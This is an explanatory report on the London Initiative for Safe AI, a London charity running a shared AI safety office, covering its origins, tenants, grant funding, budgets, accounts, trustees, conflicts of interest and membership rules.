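# Funding, governance and structure of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)

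## What LISA is and which records describe it

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office in London for people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. LISA calls itself a research centre, but most of the research comes from the office's users: small organisations, cohorts from training programmes, and researchers working alone or for an employer elsewhere. The office opened in September 2023. It now occupies 25 Holywell Row in Shoreditch, near Old Street, and LISA plans to move to King's Cross in 2027, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026).

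### Origins in MATS

LISA grew out of the London operation of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and runs mainly in Berkeley, California. In an early job notice, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, said its office shared a building with the "London AI safety hub (ex SERI MATS office)". (SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where MATS began.) In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Callum McDougall, the organiser of ARENA, a machine-learning engineering bootcamp for people entering the field, recalled that it had already held its second course in the same offices as a MATS cohort. So both trainees and small research groups were there before LISA opened.

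Much of the staff carried over too. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, LISA introduced a team of six, four of whom had worked for MATS. Two of the four, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were running MATS, which still names both as co-founders of LISA. MATS then began using the office it had helped to create. Its "extension" lets scholars who have finished the main programme continue their projects in London. Henry Sleight, the only MATS team member in the city during one such round, wrote that it could not have happened without LISA.

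### The case for a London office

In LISA's founding announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that MATS and the better PhD programmes produced more strong new researchers than existing organisations had jobs for. They said those who carried on alone were less productive, had nobody nearby to challenge their ideas, and lost time to chores such as setting up a legal body that could receive grants. Renting an ordinary desk solved little of this, because researchers there could not talk freely about sensitive work or ask a neighbour to critique a new idea. Offices such as Constellation and FAR Labs already met the need in Berkeley. According to the founders, London had no other office that hosted only AI safety professionals.

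They thought London should have one for several reasons. They wrote that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. The British government had just hosted the first AI safety summit and created an AI Safety Institute, and its officials worked within half an hour of the researchers. Britain's immigration rules were more favourable to visiting researchers than America's. Many engineers and scientists in London also wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

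The point about AI companies has become stronger. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 89,000 square feet in the King's Cross area and Anthropic leased 158,000 at 1 Triton Square, La Vie Zine reported. The point about talent is harder to check because Fox and colleagues gave no count of the people who were stuck in London. McDougall mentioned nearly 400 applicants for ARENA's third course, in early 2024. That is good evidence of demand for training, but it doesn't show where the applicants lived or whether they would have refused to move.

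The founders also answered two objections. The first was that the government's new institute made LISA redundant. They replied that the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would house fundamental research. Their work did overlap, since Apollo, one of LISA's first occupants, does evaluations. Apollo was also a partner of the institute, which the founders took as a sign that the two bodies complemented each other. The second objection was that if a few researchers account for most of the progress, those few will get jobs at AI companies and LISA will be left with everyone else. The founders answered that placing residents in industry was part of the mission, and that companies neglect many lines of research worth pursuing. This is a fair answer, but it makes LISA difficult to judge by its residents' careers, since researchers count as successes whether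 they stay or leave.

### What the office offers, and what it only promised

According to its founding announcement, LISA offered residents, the individuals who use it as their regular base, 24-hour access to desks, meeting rooms and phone booths, as well as lunches, dinners, and help with immigration, accommodation and operations. An undated page for programmes that want to run at LISA lists a workstation with a 32-inch monitor, a weekly breakfast club, regular lunchtime talks, and a pantry with breakfast food, fruit and drinks. It does not list lunches or dinners. LISA may have reduced its catering, or visiting programmes may arrange their own.

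Talks and events are a large part of what LISA offers. Early speakers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. LISA's events calendar, online by May 2026, listed a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a talk on automating research into AI control (ways of using AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted), and hackathons with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

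Early members described LISA's practical help in testimonials that it gathered for its funding appeal, so they were unlikely to include complaints. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo was grateful that LISA took care of food and office equipment. BlueDot found extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the UK government. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a company that studies how AI models work internally, met her first full-time research hire in the office. Separately, Catalyze Impact thanked the office staff when it reported on the London programme it ran for founders of new AI safety organisations in the winter of 2024/25.

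There is less evidence for LISA's immigration help. Apollo Research offers to sponsor visas itself in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job notice online by October 2025. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in which small teams each write a research paper, promises participants visa support under a government exchange scheme. Neither mentions LISA in connection with visas, though LISA may well help individual residents who have no employer in Britain.

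In the founding announcement, the founders marked some of LISA's services as upcoming. One was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that cannot yet take grants itself. Another was acting as "employer of record", meaning that LISA would be a researcher's legal employer and handle the payroll. The founders also planned annual research fellowships for people who had already done good work in the field.

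As of December 2026, there is no public sign that LISA has started sponsored projects, employing people on behalf of others, or fellowships. A summary of its strategy, online by April 2025, describes housing organisations, programmes and individuals and holding events, but mentions none of the three. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the official register entry under LISA's legal name, classes it as a charity that provides buildings, services and advice and that sponsors or undertakes research, but not as one that makes grants. This is only slight evidence that the fellowships have not started, because although charities often pay fellowships as grants to individuals, LISA could equally treat them as sponsored research. A likelier explanation for the lack of any sign of them is that LISA's funding appeal included fellowships only in the most expensive of three budgets, so they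 would be the first thing cut if donors gave less.

### Who works there in late 2026

The founding announcement named Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact as resident organisations. The programmes were ARENA, LASR Labs, the MATS extension and PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws researchers from other sciences into AI safety. By April 2025 LISA had added Pivotal, which runs nine-week research fellowships.

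Dates are easiest to find for the programmes, because their organisers publish them in calls for applicants. The dates below all come from such calls, so they are evidence of what was planned, not of who attended. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, announced a cohort at LISA from 29 June to 28 August 2026, with up to six more months of workspace for strong projects. Pivotal scheduled a second fellowship there, on defence against biological threats, from 3 August to 2 October. ARENA scheduled its ninth course, for about 30 people, from 5 October to 6 November, and LASR Labs is due to run from 11 January to 9 April 2027. In early December 2026, LISA is therefore between cohorts of these programmes, and the fellows most likely to be working there are Pivotal's, on extensions.

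Apollo Research was apparently still at LISA in 2026. ARENA and LASR Labs both list it among the organisations there, LASR Labs as late as August 2026. But in a job notice online by March 2026, Apollo Research wrote that it shares a building with LISA's offices, which would also be true if it were a neighbour with its own lease. LASR Labs also lists the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI, as being at the office.

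BlueDot Impact has mostly left LISA, though some staff may remain. In its invitation *BlueDot Leaving Party*, undated but online by June 2026, BlueDot announced a San Francisco office and wrote that most of its staff were moving there. It described three years with LISA, first in Moorgate, then in Whitechapel, then in Shoreditch. ARENA still listed BlueDot as an occupant in its call for the October course, as did LASR Labs in its call for summer 2026, but LASR Labs omitted BlueDot from its next call. The departure fits poorly with the founders' hope that London could keep people whom California would otherwise attract or lose, although BlueDot spent its first years of growth at LISA.

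Leap Labs last appears in LISA's list of April 2025. The 2026 lists do not include it, but they only give examples, so Leap Labs may have left or may just not have been chosen. It is also unclear whether MATS, the programme that LISA came from, still uses desks at LISA. In 2026 MATS had a London office and held its extension phase in the city, but it gave no address, and ARENA's list of the programmes at LISA that year does not include MATS.

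LISA has agreed to lease six floors, about 82,000 square feet, of a building that the developers Reef + Partners and BlackRock are putting up in King's Cross, La Vie Zine reported on 6 December 2026. At a typical office density of 100 square feet a person, the space would hold around 800 people, whereas the early funding appeal budgeted for 120. Krzysztof Bar, LISA's chief executive, said that LISA had outgrown its current space and wanted room for existing organisations and "for the ones that do not exist yet".

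### Funders and legal terms

AI safety non-profits, including LISA, rely on a small number of philanthropic funders. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It investigates and recommends grants, but a separate foundation, Good Ventures, pays for many of them, which is why the phrase "recommended a grant" appears on Open Philanthropy's pages. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a smaller grant programme, paid for LISA's first six months, according to the funding appeal. LISA then asked Open Philanthropy for more money and also approached the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

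Open Philanthropy recommended one grant to LISA for general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* describes another grant, over two years, specifically for the shared office. The difference matters less to LISA, whose main activity is the office, than to a charity with many projects, where it can determine which projects survive.

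LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd. It is a charitable company, so it must obey both company law and charity law. It registered as a charity in January 2025, sixteen months after its office opened. A charity may spend money only on its charitable objects, the purposes set out in its governing document. LISA's two objects are to advance education in AI safety, chiefly through research and public debate, and to protect the public's safety and health by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI. Running an office is not one of these objects, so spending on desks and meeting rooms counts as charitable only if it serves education or public safety. The trustees, who are also the company's directors, are legally responsible for the charity, even if paid managers run it from day to day.

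### The records

Outsiders can learn about LISA's funding and management from funders' grant pages, public registers, and LISA's own publications. A grant page typically gives the size of an award, a one-sentence statement of its purpose, and sometimes its duration. Details of how LISA spent the money would be in its accounts.

Registers are better for legal facts, such as the trustees' names and the wording of the charity's objects, but they rely on the charity to report changes, and copies go out of date. One copy of the Charity Commission's entry lists five trustees. Open Charities' *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a more recent copy of the same data, lists six, the newest appointed in April 2026. Even a current list of trustees doesn't show who makes day-to-day decisions, such as which applicants get desks.

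LISA's own pages give the fullest account of how the office is supposed to work, but they are the weakest source on whether it works that way in practice. For example, the founding announcement sets out a plan to supervise research fellows through biweekly meetings with the research director and a progress report every three months, but LISA may never have appointed a research director.

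## Who pays for LISA: grant records, budgets and accounts

Public records show about $3.7 million in grants to LISA since 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended over 90% of that money, and Lightspeed Grants recommended the rest. LISA also charges many of its members, but it hasn't published its prices or how much it earns from these charges. The available figures from its accounts end in June 2024.

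### Open Philanthropy's four grants

The latest known grant is also the largest. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,268,000 in March 2025, more than twice what it had recommended eight months earlier (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025).

| Date | Amount | In US dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| By May 2024 | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | The shared office |
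| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |
| Total | | $3,444,358 | |

Three of the grants, worth about three-quarters of the money, were for general support. Open Philanthropy filed the first grant under potential risks from advanced AI and the later ones under a different programme, which it described in 2024 as growing and empowering the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy seems to have come to see LISA more as a service to the field than as a research group.

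Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) dates the £563,600 grant to July 2024 and mentions earlier support from November 2023, without giving the amount. That support was almost certainly the $237,000. LISA wrote in its Manifund appeal, after the office opened, that only its first six months were funded, which it would hardly have done if it already had a two-year grant. Open Philanthropy gives no date for the two-year office grant, but had published it by May 2024. If the two years began that spring, the money ran out around spring 2026.

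As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) newer than the one from March 2025. There may be one, since funders often publish grants months after making them. LISA is still running its office and has agreed to lease a much bigger one, so either the March 2025 grant has lasted a long time or LISA has received other money.

### Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

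In 2023, Lightspeed Grants awarded LISA, then called MATS London Ltd, $282,300 from Jaan Tallinn, in tranches of $185,300 and $97,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published the award alongside its own, named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, to receive the money, presumably because LISA's company was not yet a charity. LISA later hoped to offer newer groups similar help as a fiscal sponsor.

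LISA also hoped for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund itself, but neither the Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) nor its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists LISA. Both list organisations that have worked from LISA's office. In 2024 the Fund recommended $639,000 for MATS and $251,000 for Apollo Research. In 2025 it recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, $289,000 for MATS and $74,000 for Catalyze Impact.

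LISA's absence is slightly informative because of how the Fund chooses grantees. Each panel member estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Software then allocates the money by having the members take turns, with their estimates setting their priorities. The members discuss the result and revise their estimates, and the funder decides how much weight to give each member. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that this process tends to favour a project that at least one person is excited about over one that everybody would accept.

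An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund needs only one strong supporter, so if LISA applied in both years, it probably failed to find one. But LISA may never have applied, and the Fund doesn't publish all of its recommendations, though it publishes most. The Fund seems willing to pay for hubs, since it recommended $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub in 2025. For 2026, it expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and planned to announce its choices in the autumn.

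### The budget LISA put to donors

In its Manifund appeal, LISA asked for at least a year of funding and offered donors three budgets. LISA pays its bills in pounds but stated the budgets in dollars, using a rate of $1.27 to the pound.

| Tier | What it covers | Cost a year | In pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff wages and minimal office functions, with room for 120 researchers | $1.22 million | £0.96 million |
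| Core | Basic, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million | £1.80 million |
| Core + Fellowships | Core, plus research fellowships | $3.74 million | £2.94 million |

The Basic tier works out at about $10,000 a year for each researcher and the Core tier at $19,000, apparently without adding any desks. LISA did not explain why subsidies would nearly double the cost of an office that already had room for everyone. Perhaps the Basic budget left out rent that members would cover through their fees, and the Core budget included it so that donors would pay it instead. If so, $1.22 million was less than the full cost of the office.

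Fellowships add another $1.46 million. Ten fellows at about $100,000 each account for $1 million of this, which leaves $460,000, or $46,000 per fellow. The remainder might cover supervision, computing and administration. LISA published no breakdown but invited donors to ask for one.

The known grants have mostly come close to covering the Basic budget. For the first six months, Open Philanthropy's $237,000 and the full Lightspeed award come to $519,300, or 85% of half a year's Basic budget. For the year from mid-2024, half of the two-year office grant plus the July 2024 grant comes to £883,600 (about $1.15 million), which is 92% of the Basic budget in pounds and roughly half of the Core one. This assumes that the July grant covered a full year. Open Philanthropy stated no period and recommended more money only eight months later, so the grant may have covered a shorter one.

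The period matters even more for the March 2025 grant. If LISA spent it in one year, it had £1,588,000, including the other half of the office grant, which is not far short of the Core budget. If the grant covered two years, LISA had £954,000 in the first, almost exactly the Basic budget, and £634,000 in the second, after the office grant ended.

LISA's costs have probably risen since it drew up these budgets. In early 2025 it advertised for a chief executive, a role that the team in the Manifund appeal did not have. The salary offered, £95,000 to £125,000, would alone take up 10% to 13% of the Basic budget.

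### What members pay

Fees presumably cover some of the gap between the grants and LISA's costs. In the founding announcement, Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA charged long-term residents rates that depended on their circumstances and hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free. The founders encouraged people who couldn't afford to pay to get in touch, because they did not want a lack of money to keep anyone from doing leading research.

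LISA has not published its rates, even on its page for prospective programmes, so it is unclear whether a training programme pays per participant, pays a lump sum, or pays nothing.

Some of LISA's fee income may come from the same funder as its grants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 in January 2025 for ARENA, the engineering bootcamp that runs at LISA. It had also supported ARENA in July 2024, the same month as one of LISA's own grants. If ARENA pays LISA for its space, Open Philanthropy is supporting the office both directly and through a tenant. Neither organisation has published what ARENA pays, so the share of LISA's fee income that comes this way is unknown.

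Three other members, PIBBSS, MATS and Catalyze Impact, have had support from Tallinn, so any fees they pay would give LISA some indirect income from a second large donor. The most independent money probably comes from residents with outside employers. In the chief executive notice, LISA counted individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. Some of these may pay for desks, but LISA did not say how many do.

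Charging tenants for desks is useful even when the same funder supports both them and the office. A programme that has to pay has a reason to compare LISA with other offices, and the funder can see what the space is worth to the people in it, which is harder to see when desks are free. However, a direct grant to LISA also helps researchers who have no programme or employer to pay for them, the people the founders were most worried about.

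### The accounts

LISA's company filed its first accounts in March 2025. They cover the period from June 2023, when the founders set it up, to 30 June 2024. Endole, a website that summarises company filings, shows assets of £517,020 and liabilities of £213,990, which leaves net assets of about £303,000. LISA had five employees.

Endole's summary gives no figures for LISA's turnover, income, spending or staff costs, so it doesn't show how much members paid in the office's first year. British law lets small companies leave the profit and loss account out of their public filings, and LISA seems to have done so.

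Only £25,770 of LISA's assets was cash in the bank, enough for about ten days at the Basic tier's rate of spending. The position was probably less alarming than it looks, because the accounts closed just before the July 2024 grant, and the other £491,000 may have included grant money that another charity was holding for LISA. But it may also have included furniture or a deposit on the office, which LISA could not have used to pay wages. For the same reason, the £303,000 does not measure LISA's reserves, the money a charity is free to spend.

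Later accounts should be more useful because LISA is now a charity, and accounting rules require it to report its sources of income, spending and staff pay. The company's accounts for the year to June 2025 were due at Companies House, the register of British companies, by 31 March 2026, but no figures from them had appeared by December. The Charity Commission showed no financial history for LISA in September 2025. In May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* still had the label "Recently registered", which would be consistent with a charity not yet having filed its first annual return.

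### Depending on one funder

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended 92% of the grant money that LISA is known to have received. Its share of LISA's total income must be lower, because members pay fees and some donors may not publish their gifts. Even so, the grants are so close in size to the Basic budget that LISA would struggle to keep the office open if Coefficient Giving stopped its support and nobody replaced it.

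Desk fees would give LISA limited protection if Coefficient Giving cut its spending on AI safety as a whole, because programmes such as ARENA could lose money at the same time and would then be less able to pay for desks. LISA would be safer if the same number of tenants had a wider mix of funders.

Dependence might also affect who gets a desk. LISA wants to house many approaches to AI safety because nobody knows which will work. A charity with one main donor has a reason to prefer applicants whom that donor would like, even if the donor never asks it to. There is no public evidence that this has happened at LISA, and Open Philanthropy's general support makes it less likely because it left most spending decisions to LISA.

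There is a reasonable case for relying on a single funder, at least for a while. Open Philanthropy funded LISA repeatedly, and its last grant was the largest. For a staff of five, one application to a funder that already knows the field takes much less time than many applications to small donors. Coefficient Giving also has a reason to keep the office open if other projects it funds depend on the space.

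LISA may not have had much choice, either. In a call for proposals that Granted AI reposted, Coefficient Giving wrote that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in hearing about the grants it recommends, but that each gives far less to the issue than Coefficient Giving does and they usually want to fund only a narrow subset of its recommendations. Such donors may be reluctant to pay for a shared office's rent and wages.

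Coefficient Giving itself wants more donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a broader funding base would make the field more resilient and let it explore more lines of research. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem is real, since the largest funder has little to gain from exaggerating the risks of its own dominance.

LISA had reached a similar view by early 2025. When it advertised for a chief executive, it listed "widening the donor base and developing revenue streams" among the duties and asked for experience of raising money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute, government initiatives or similar sources. Some of these funders are linked. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $522,000 of Tallinn's money for Longview and $51,000 for the Foresight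 Institute. Both sums were for general support, so they don't show whose money those two bodies pass on to others, but they do show how few large donors fund the field. Government money would be more clearly independent of these donors.

Matching grants are another way to bring in new donors. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began promising some recipients money on condition that they raise more from other people. Of the $1,014,000 it recommended for PIBBSS, $994,000 was a matching pledge. LISA could use such a pledge to attract small donors, but relying on it for rent would be risky because the donations might not arrive by the time rent is due, or at all.

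No grant from a new funder has become public since the chief executive notice, and the planned move to King's Cross will make the question of who pays more urgent. At the Basic tier's cost of about $10,000 a head, an office for 800 people would need around $8 million a year, more than twice the total of all LISA's known grants. A larger office should need fewer staff per person, but rent in a new building could easily cancel out that saving. Unless Coefficient Giving pays for most of the cost, LISA will need far more money from its tenants than its early promise of subsidised desks implied.

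## Who runs LISA: public registers and job notices

Six trustees are legally responsible for LISA, and its chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, manages it. When LISA opened its office, it was an ordinary company rather than a charity, and two of its founders managed it and also sat on its board.

### How a company became a charity

The founders incorporated LISA's company, number 14942848, three months before the office opened. It is limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, so it has no shareholders to collect profits, and its members owe only a small fixed sum if it fails. The Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives most of the later dates, and its *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD* gives the date of registration.

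| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June 2023 | The founders incorporate the company |
| 24 October 2023 | The company changes its name |
| 25 July 2024 | The company adopts new articles, the rules for running it |
| 10 January 2025 | Companies House registers an amendment to the articles |
| 14 January 2025 | The Charity Commission registers the company as charity 1211693 |

LISA's earlier name was almost certainly MATS London Ltd. Lightspeed Grants used that name for it in 2023, but the Charity Commission gives only the date of the name change.

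The new articles of July 2024 look like the main step towards becoming a charity. Mike Brozowski, James Fox and Christian Smith resigned as directors on the day the company adopted them, according to Endole. A charity's directors are its trustees, who normally serve without pay unless the charity has special permission to pay them. Brozowski and Fox worked for LISA as managers, so leaving the board let them keep their salaries. Smith was already an unpaid director, so pay doesn't explain his resignation. But he was running MATS with Ryan Kidd, who stayed on the board, so his resignation left MATS with one seat instead of two.

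Companies House received the January 2025 amendment to LISA's articles four days before LISA became a charity. The Charity Commission often asks applicants to reword their articles before registering them, which is the most likely reason for the change.

Changing a company's articles takes three-quarters of the votes of its legal members, who are not the researchers and organisations that LISA calls members. In many charitable companies the only legal members are the trustees, and this may be true of LISA too. In a November 2024 job notice for a front-of-house coordinator, LISA wrote that members led its hub. That may fairly describe the office's culture, but the office's members have only an advisory board, which cannot appoint or remove trustees.

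Endole also lists one unnamed "controller" of the company. British companies must report anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint most of the directors. If LISA's entry is current, one person or organisation has more say over the board than an ordinary trustee. But the entry could date from 2023, when fewer people may have held votes.

### What the charitable objects allow

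The first object in LISA's articles is to advance education in AI safety, mainly in two ways. One is to support and conduct "wide-ranging and interdisciplinary research" and publish useful results. The other is to contribute "in a broad and diverse way" to public debate and raise awareness of the subject.

The second object, protecting the public, extends to the governance and regulation of AI, so LISA can campaign on AI policy. In English law a charity can't have a political purpose, such as getting a particular bill passed or helping a party to win. It can campaign for a change in the law to further its charitable objects, but campaigning can't be all it does, and it can't back a party or candidate. LISA could therefore tell the government which rules it wants for AI companies, but it couldn't endorse politicians who promised to introduce them.

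Education is more delicate, because a charity can't count one-sided political persuasion as education. In 2000 the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a project for teaching the public about militarism and disarmament, because its main aim was to challenge Western governments' defence policies. An AI safety charity could face the same problem if it taught only that governments should halt AI development. This is probably why LISA's first object includes phrases like "broad and diverse". When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it asked for experience of maintaining a "non-partisan space" that valued a wide range of evidence-based views.

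The promise to publish useful results could also cause trouble, because some AI safety researchers hold back findings that might help people misuse a model. The word "useful" gives LISA some room for this, but charity law generally treats research as a public benefit only if other people can learn from it, so LISA would find it hard to justify supporting much work that stayed secret.

Private benefit is a more everyday concern, because a cheap desk in central London is worth money to whoever gets it. A charity may benefit private people and companies only incidentally, as a necessary result or by-product of pursuing its objects. A subsidised desk for an independent researcher who publishes work on AI safety should pass this test easily. A subsidised desk for a company's employee is harder to defend, since it saves the company rent. LISA said in its Manifund appeal that it housed remote workers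 affiliated with the companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. LISA varies its rates, so it can avoid the problem by charging such people the full cost. But it doesn't publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Becoming a charity changed how LISA described itself more than what it did, and its main project was still the office. In the November 2024 notice, its mission was to advance AI safety and reduce the risk of global catastrophes. By the time it advertised for a chief executive, it described itself as a charity "dedicated to advancing education", and the rest of the description followed its charitable objects almost word for word.

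### The trustees

In May 2026 the Charity Commission listed six trustees: Charles Ciumei KC (chair), Connor Campbell, Adam Gleave, Ryan Kidd, David Norman and Andrew Sutton. Open Charities listed the same six in June. Campbell, the newest trustee, joined on 19 March 2026 according to the Charity Commission and on 23 April according to Open Charities. Open Charities' listing is later, so LISA may have corrected the date in between. The difference would matter only if the validity of a decision made in those five weeks depended on Campbell's vote.

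The board seems to have been stable since LISA became a charity. Endole's November 2025 count of eight officers matches the five trustees then serving plus the three directors who resigned in July 2024, so apparently nobody else had joined and left. Gleave was a director by the end of September 2024 and Sutton by the start of November, so the board had begun to bring in people from outside the founding team before LISA registered as a charity.

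Ciumei is almost certainly the barrister described in MBL Seminars' *Charles Ciumei KC*. (KC stands for King's Counsel, a rank for senior barristers.) The page does not mention LISA, but the name is very unusual and the barrister is studying for a master's degree in AI. He specialises in technology disputes, data protection and employment law at Essex Court Chambers. His work on confidential information and cyber security is relevant to an office where separate organisations do sensitive research close to one another.

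Gleave is co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, according to its *London Alignment Workshop* (2026). Kidd says in *About* that he co-leads MATS, which has supported 446 researchers.

The register doesn't list trustees' occupations. The names Connor Campbell, David Norman and Andrew Sutton are common enough that matching them to public profiles would be guesswork.

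### Trustees who work in the same field

Kidd has ties to three of the six programmes that LISA named as users of its office when it advertised for a chief executive. He helps to run MATS and lists himself as an adviser to Pivotal and Catalyze Impact. He is also a "regrantor" on the website Manifund, with a budget to give to projects he chooses. LISA has appealed for money on the same website, so he could be both the giver of a grant and part of the organisation receiving it.

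Gleave's position is different, because FAR.AI is more a peer of LISA than a tenant. FAR.AI runs FAR Labs, the Berkeley counterpart of LISA's office. The two organisations may ask the same donors to fund similar work, and both hold events in London, where FAR.AI ran a two-day research workshop in March 2026. They may also want to work together. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues listed Gleave among the early speakers at the office and hoped to strengthen LISA's partnership with FAR.AI. If the two organisations made a formal agreement, Gleave would have a duty to each of them.

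None of this disqualifies Kidd or Gleave from being a trustee. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must avoid conflicts of interest that the company has not properly authorised, and they must tell the other directors about any interest in a deal the company is considering. The Charity Commission generally expects a trustee with a conflict to leave the discussion and not vote, and the charity to record this. So if MATS asked LISA for cheaper desks, Kidd would have to declare his job at MATS and let the others decide whether the discount was good for LISA. Advising an organisation is a weaker tie than running it, but Kidd would be wise to declare his roles at Pivotal and Catalyze Impact too.

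Stricter rules apply when a charity pays a trustee or a trustee's business. At LISA, MATS would more often be paying the charity, and the main risk is that LISA charges it too little. LISA's future accounts may help show whether it does, because charities have to disclose certain transactions with their trustees and connected organisations. The Charity Commission's March 2026 entry for LISA listed no declared policies, and so none on conflicts of interest. This is weak evidence that LISA lacks one, because charities usually declare their policies in an annual return and LISA may not have filed its first.

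LISA benefits a good deal from having these two on its board, because the trustees have to judge whether the chief executive's plans would make AI safer. People who knew only law and accounting could check the budget but not the research strategy. Kidd also knows from MATS what new researchers need from an office.

The loss of independence seems acceptable. The other four trustees have no known role at an organisation that uses LISA or resembles it, though this is weak evidence for the three whose backgrounds are unclear. If Kidd and Gleave both withdrew from a decision, these four could still make it, provided that LISA's articles let four trustees act. MATS had much more influence over the board before July 2024, because the directors then included both of its leaders and Brozowski, who had managed the business side of its London programme.

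The move to King's Cross will probably make conflicts more frequent. LISA will have several hundred more places to fill, and MATS is an obvious potential tenant because it runs a large programme and already has a London office. If MATS does become a tenant, its rent could be a significant sum for both organisations.

### From two directors to a chief executive

At first Brozowski and Fox led LISA together. Brozowski (spelled Brzozowski in company filings) was operations director. He had run operations for several financial technology firms before joining MATS in London. Fox was research director, in charge of research priorities and strategy, while finishing a doctorate in AI safety at Oxford. Joe Murray ran the research centre day to day, and Nina Wolff-Ingham was the office manager.

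Kidd and Smith were non-executive directors, whose job is to oversee a company rather than manage it. They were unpaid and also had MATS to run. Brozowski and Fox, who managed LISA, sat on the board that was supposed to supervise them, so Kidd and Smith may have been the only check on their work. Brozowski and Fox left the board in July 2024, which separated LISA's management from its oversight.

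LISA advertised for a chief executive a few weeks after it became a charity. According to a reply below the notice on the forum LessWrong, Brozowski and Fox made up the leadership team and LISA had never had a chief executive. In another comment, someone asked why LISA wanted one now.

The duties in the notice suggest why LISA wanted a single chief executive. The chief executive would develop LISA's vision, choose between options for growth, raise money, and manage relations with funders, member organisations and suppliers. These tasks didn't clearly belong to either an operations director or a research director. The chief executive would also coordinate admissions, manage risk, and write strategy documents and analyses of LISA's impact. A single manager would also be easier for the unpaid trustees to supervise, because they would have to settle any disagreement between two equal leaders.

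The chief executive would lead five full-time staff and report to the trustees. The salary was roughly three to four times the £28,000 to £32,000 that LISA had offered its front-of-house coordinator, with more available for an exceptional candidate. Benefits included daily lunches and dinners, so LISA was apparently still serving both in early 2025.

LISA valued management experience more than AI safety expertise. It wanted someone who had been a senior manager, executive or start-up founder, and it called an interest in AI safety "critical" but previous experience of the field only "desirable". Its description of an excellent candidate still included substantial knowledge of AI safety, which applicants could demonstrate by having published research or assessed grant applications. Applicants had two rounds of interviews with a written test in between. The deadline was 24 February on two forums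 but 28 February on LISA's own copy of the notice, so LISA may have extended it to attract more candidates.

Fox has since left LISA. Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox* calls him its former research director and says he now leads the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds scientific research. It is unclear when he moved or whether LISA replaced him. If it didn't, LISA has lost its senior research specialist, and the trustees depend more on what Kidd and Gleave know about the field. Fox's new job also gives LISA a contact at a possible funder, although it may prefer to fund research projects rather than an office.

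Bar was chief executive by December 2026, when La Vie Zine quoted him on the King's Cross lease. LISA doesn't seem to have announced when he started, so he may have answered the 2025 advertisement or succeeded somebody who did. It is also unclear whether Brozowski still runs operations.

Bar could negotiate the lease, but the trustees are still responsible for the decision to take it on. If LISA signed through its charitable company, the company would owe the rent, and the trustees would not normally have to pay it themselves. They could become personally liable if they let LISA run up debts after they knew, or should have known, that it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency.

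## How members are chosen: LISA's published rules

LISA's stated criteria for admitting members are fit with its mission, research competence and cultural fit. At first, its two managers applied these criteria with an advisory board of people from organisations already in the office. LISA has since made admissions part of the chief executive's job, but its fullest explanation of the process is still the founding announcement, published before it had a chief executive.

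### Types of membership

In May 2024 LISA listed four types of membership, and the same list was still online in September 2025. The latest known version, online by December 2025, lists only two types, visiting and organisation members.

| Type | What members get | Listed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Talks, workshops and other events | No |
| Visiting | Communal areas, an invitation to LISA's online chat, and the right to book a desk | Yes |
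| Resident | A regular base with access at any hour, and permission to host visitors | No |
| Organisation | Fixed or shared desks with residents' privileges, a private office if one is free, and the right to run events and programmes | Yes |

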